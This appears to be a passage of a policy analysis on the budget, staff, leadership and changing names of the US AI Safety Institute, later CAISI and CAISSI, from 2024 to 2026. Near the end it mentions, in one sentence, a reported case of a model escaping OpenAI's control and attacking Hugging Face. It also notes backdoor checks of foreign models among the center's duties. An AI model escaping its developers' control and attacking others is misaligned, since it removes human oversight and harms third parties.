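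Other parts of NIST did some of the work that outsiders credited to the institute. Tabassi, the agency's chief AI advisor, listed the draft guidance on generative AI, secure software and synthetic content among NIST's broader AI achievements, and Kelly presented the institute's plans separately.

The table compares the plans in the FY2025 request with later events.

| Planned with the increase | What is known to have happened |
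|---|---|
| 44 new AI positions | NIST had 93 AI positions in FY2026, up from a base of 28, but it had changed its budget categories |
| $14.0 million in grants | NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million in 2024 for a center on testing AI; no sign of a larger program |
| $13.45 million in research contracts | No sign of contracts on this scale |
| New testbeds | Tabassi scheduled Dioptra, software for testing AI models, for July 2024; no sign of the testbeds in the request |
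| Three benchmarks evaluated on those testbeds in 2025 | No sign of any |

The staff figures are surprising because NIST had expected to reach only 72 AI positions even with the full increase. Part of the rise may come from counting existing employees under a new heading. NIST's budget tables also group all its AI staff together, so they do not show how many worked at the institute.

Funding did not grow as much. NIST had $56.0 million for AI in FY2026, about two-thirds of the $82.7 million it had requested for FY2025. The FY2026 amount works out to roughly $600,000 per position, compared with $1.15 million in the original plan. If the two sets of figures are even roughly comparable, NIST gave up more in outside grants and contracts than in jobs.

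### Money and people from elsewhere

The institute's largest known source of outside money was the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. In July 2024 the fund awarded the institute $10 million to build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, write guidance and do technical research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The fund justified the award by saying that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them.

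This was as much as Congress allowed the institute in a year, but it was a loan. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger budget for CAISI, divides the loan between FY2025 and FY2026 and estimates that the center had about $15 million in FY2026. NIST's budget tables show a $4.3 million transfer "for IT modernization" in FY2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. That was probably the first part of the loan, though the tables do not name the fund. They list no second transfer for FY2026, so IFP's estimate may be a little high. Even $15 million is less than 40% of the $40.1 million NIST had wanted for the institute in FY2025.

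NIST could also have moved more of its own money, but it would have had to exceed Congress's $10 million ceiling. IFP estimates that about 70% of the agency's research account is flexible and suggests shifting some of it to CAISI.

Borrowed staff were another substitute. Other agencies can lend employees without charge, and universities and nonprofits can lend them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP calls such arrangements piecemeal and thinks they could not support even a minimal version of the center. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited outside experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers.

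Companies also contributed work. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluation tools. Their first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses, and experts compiled 600 questions. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

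DualChem is useful to a center with little money to build its own tests. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, and its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company could repeat the process in any field the government chose. But a center that relies on partners this way can only do work that a partner is willing to take on.

### NIST's buildings

NIST's buildings were a more visible funding problem. The agency's budget summary, *FY 2025*, cited a National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine estimate that about 63% of NIST's research facilities failed federal standards for acceptable condition. The Academies found that poor conditions had delayed important technology and national security work, damaged specialized equipment and reduced staff productivity. Physics World's *From 'national treasure' to 'failing facilities'* reported the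 Academies' conclusion that the state of the labs was "severely" compromising NIST's ability to function.

The Washington Post connected this to AI in a March 2024 article by Cat Zakrzewski headlined "This agency is tasked with keeping AI safe. Its offices are crumbling". Advocates cited the article for more than a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and other groups cited it in a May 2025 letter to senators, which said researchers were relying on makeshift repairs and workarounds. At the May 2024 hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said the conditions had put some staff "in real danger", according to Taylor.

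In its January 2025 memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between its employees' safety and its core research. The warning was reasonable for the agency as a whole, but Congress funds repairs through a separate construction account, so the $47.7 million for AI would not have repaired any buildings. Congress cut NIST's maintenance money by about a third in FY2024, from $130.0 million to $87.8 million, and kept it there in FY2025. The worst conditions were in the laboratories in Maryland and Colorado, whereas Kelly had described offices in San Francisco and Washington. The poor condition of the buildings therefore probably hurt the institute's reputation more than its tests.

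### Resources, authority and credibility

The main doubt about credibility in 2024 was whether NIST could handle its new duties. In January, Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024) asked whether an agency with 3,400 employees could meet growing demand in AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing. In March, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists asked how NIST could carry out Biden's order when Congress had cut its budget "by nearly 12%". Axios reported that Joseph Hoefer, who led AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, called the funding level a "huge setback" for the agency.

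Both were criticizing Congress, and neither questioned the quality of the institute's work. Kaushik's percentage makes the cut to research look larger than it was. NIST's total budget fell by about 10%, largely because Congress provided less for construction. The budget for NIST's own research fell by 3.7%.

The American center had far less money and fewer staff than its British counterpart. The British body, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, lists £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, put the American center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, put the gap at almost six to one because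 it included the loan. It also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff.

According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. This fits the difference in resources but is limited evidence, since companies decide what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported problems privately.

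AI companies continued to support the institute despite its small budget. In December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were asking Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). OpenAI again asked for more money and support for CAISI in 2026. Britain also kept an agreement with the center to share research and model testing.

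Transformer argued that CAISI lacked authority as well as money. In 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what it could do, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies were legally required to act on CAISI's findings. The British institute also has no regulatory powers, but its chief technology officer advises the prime minister and it works closely with the country's cybersecurity agency.

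This explains CAISI's limited influence well, but not how many models the center could test or how thoroughly, which depends on people and computing power. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Obernolte that the experts who test models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that bringing them into government "does require resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

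Some Republicans had doubts about the mission itself. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was a vocal critic of Biden's executive order, and JD Vance had argued before becoming vice president that too much regulation would protect established companies from startups. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or a form of censorship. These objections were mostly to Biden's policy and to regulation, which was never NIST's job. Ball thought a Republican administration could do focused work on major AI risks. The conservative case against the institute weakened once a Republican administration had changed its purpose. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* later urged Congress to authorize CAISI, give it more money and protect its mission from political turnover.

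### Departures, cuts and a new name in 2025

Locascio left NIST at the start of 2025 to run the American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit. Kelly announced her departure in early February, about two weeks after Trump revoked the order behind much of the institute's work. Her farewell message praised the institute's expertise and did not blame its budget. The change of administration is the most likely reason she left.

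On February 19, news outlets reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, which usually lasts a year. Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense". The plan also seemed inconsistent with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI expertise at his confirmation hearing.

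More money would not have protected these employees. If Congress had passed the increase on time, the institute would have hired more people, and more of its staff would have been on probation. A statute securing the institute's existence might not have protected their jobs either.

By early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions, roughly a fifth of its workforce, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Kevin Stine, director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, attributed the losses to measures such as resignations and voluntary deferments. His laboratory, whose work includes AI, lost about 89 people and had 289 left. Congress had kept NIST's research funding flat in FY2025, so the administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce explains these losses better than appropriations do.

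Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and focused its mission more on national security and foreign AI. It kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties included looking for backdoors in foreign models and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This was a change of policy, which Lutnick could make without Congress because no statute had established the institute.

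The administration did not add money for the new mission at first. NIST (2025) requested no program increases for FY2026, although the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI a long list of tasks.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI has continued to test models, but it has had little stable leadership. According to Transformer, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, in April 2026 after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

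In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to ask about the reported order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST's website still features CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, so either the center published it shortly before the order or the order allowed exceptions.

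Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center. Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the arrangement could bring the center more attention and possibly more money.

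Doubts about the center's credibility in 2026 therefore concerned its independence as much as its capacity. A larger appropriation would not have kept Burns in his job or reversed the order on publishing. A statute authorizing the center might not have done so either, unless it also required the center to publish its results or limited the president's power to dismiss its director.

By October the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported that Trump had ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is still the industry's main government contact for testing. It is also responsible for assessing American and foreign models,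 tracking international competition, and coordinating evaluations with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

The lack of money matters most for this workload. IFP estimates that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million a year, enough for basic evaluations and standards but not for many of its secondary tasks. It estimates that carrying out everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million, assuming salaries of about $195,000 for technical staff. IFP was arguing for a larger budget, but it based its figures on discussions with evaluation organizations and on staffing at similar bodies. At the July 2026 hearing with Kratsios, Obernolte repeated his own figure of about $100 million a year. He cited OpenAI's disclosure that week that it had lost control of a model, which then attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
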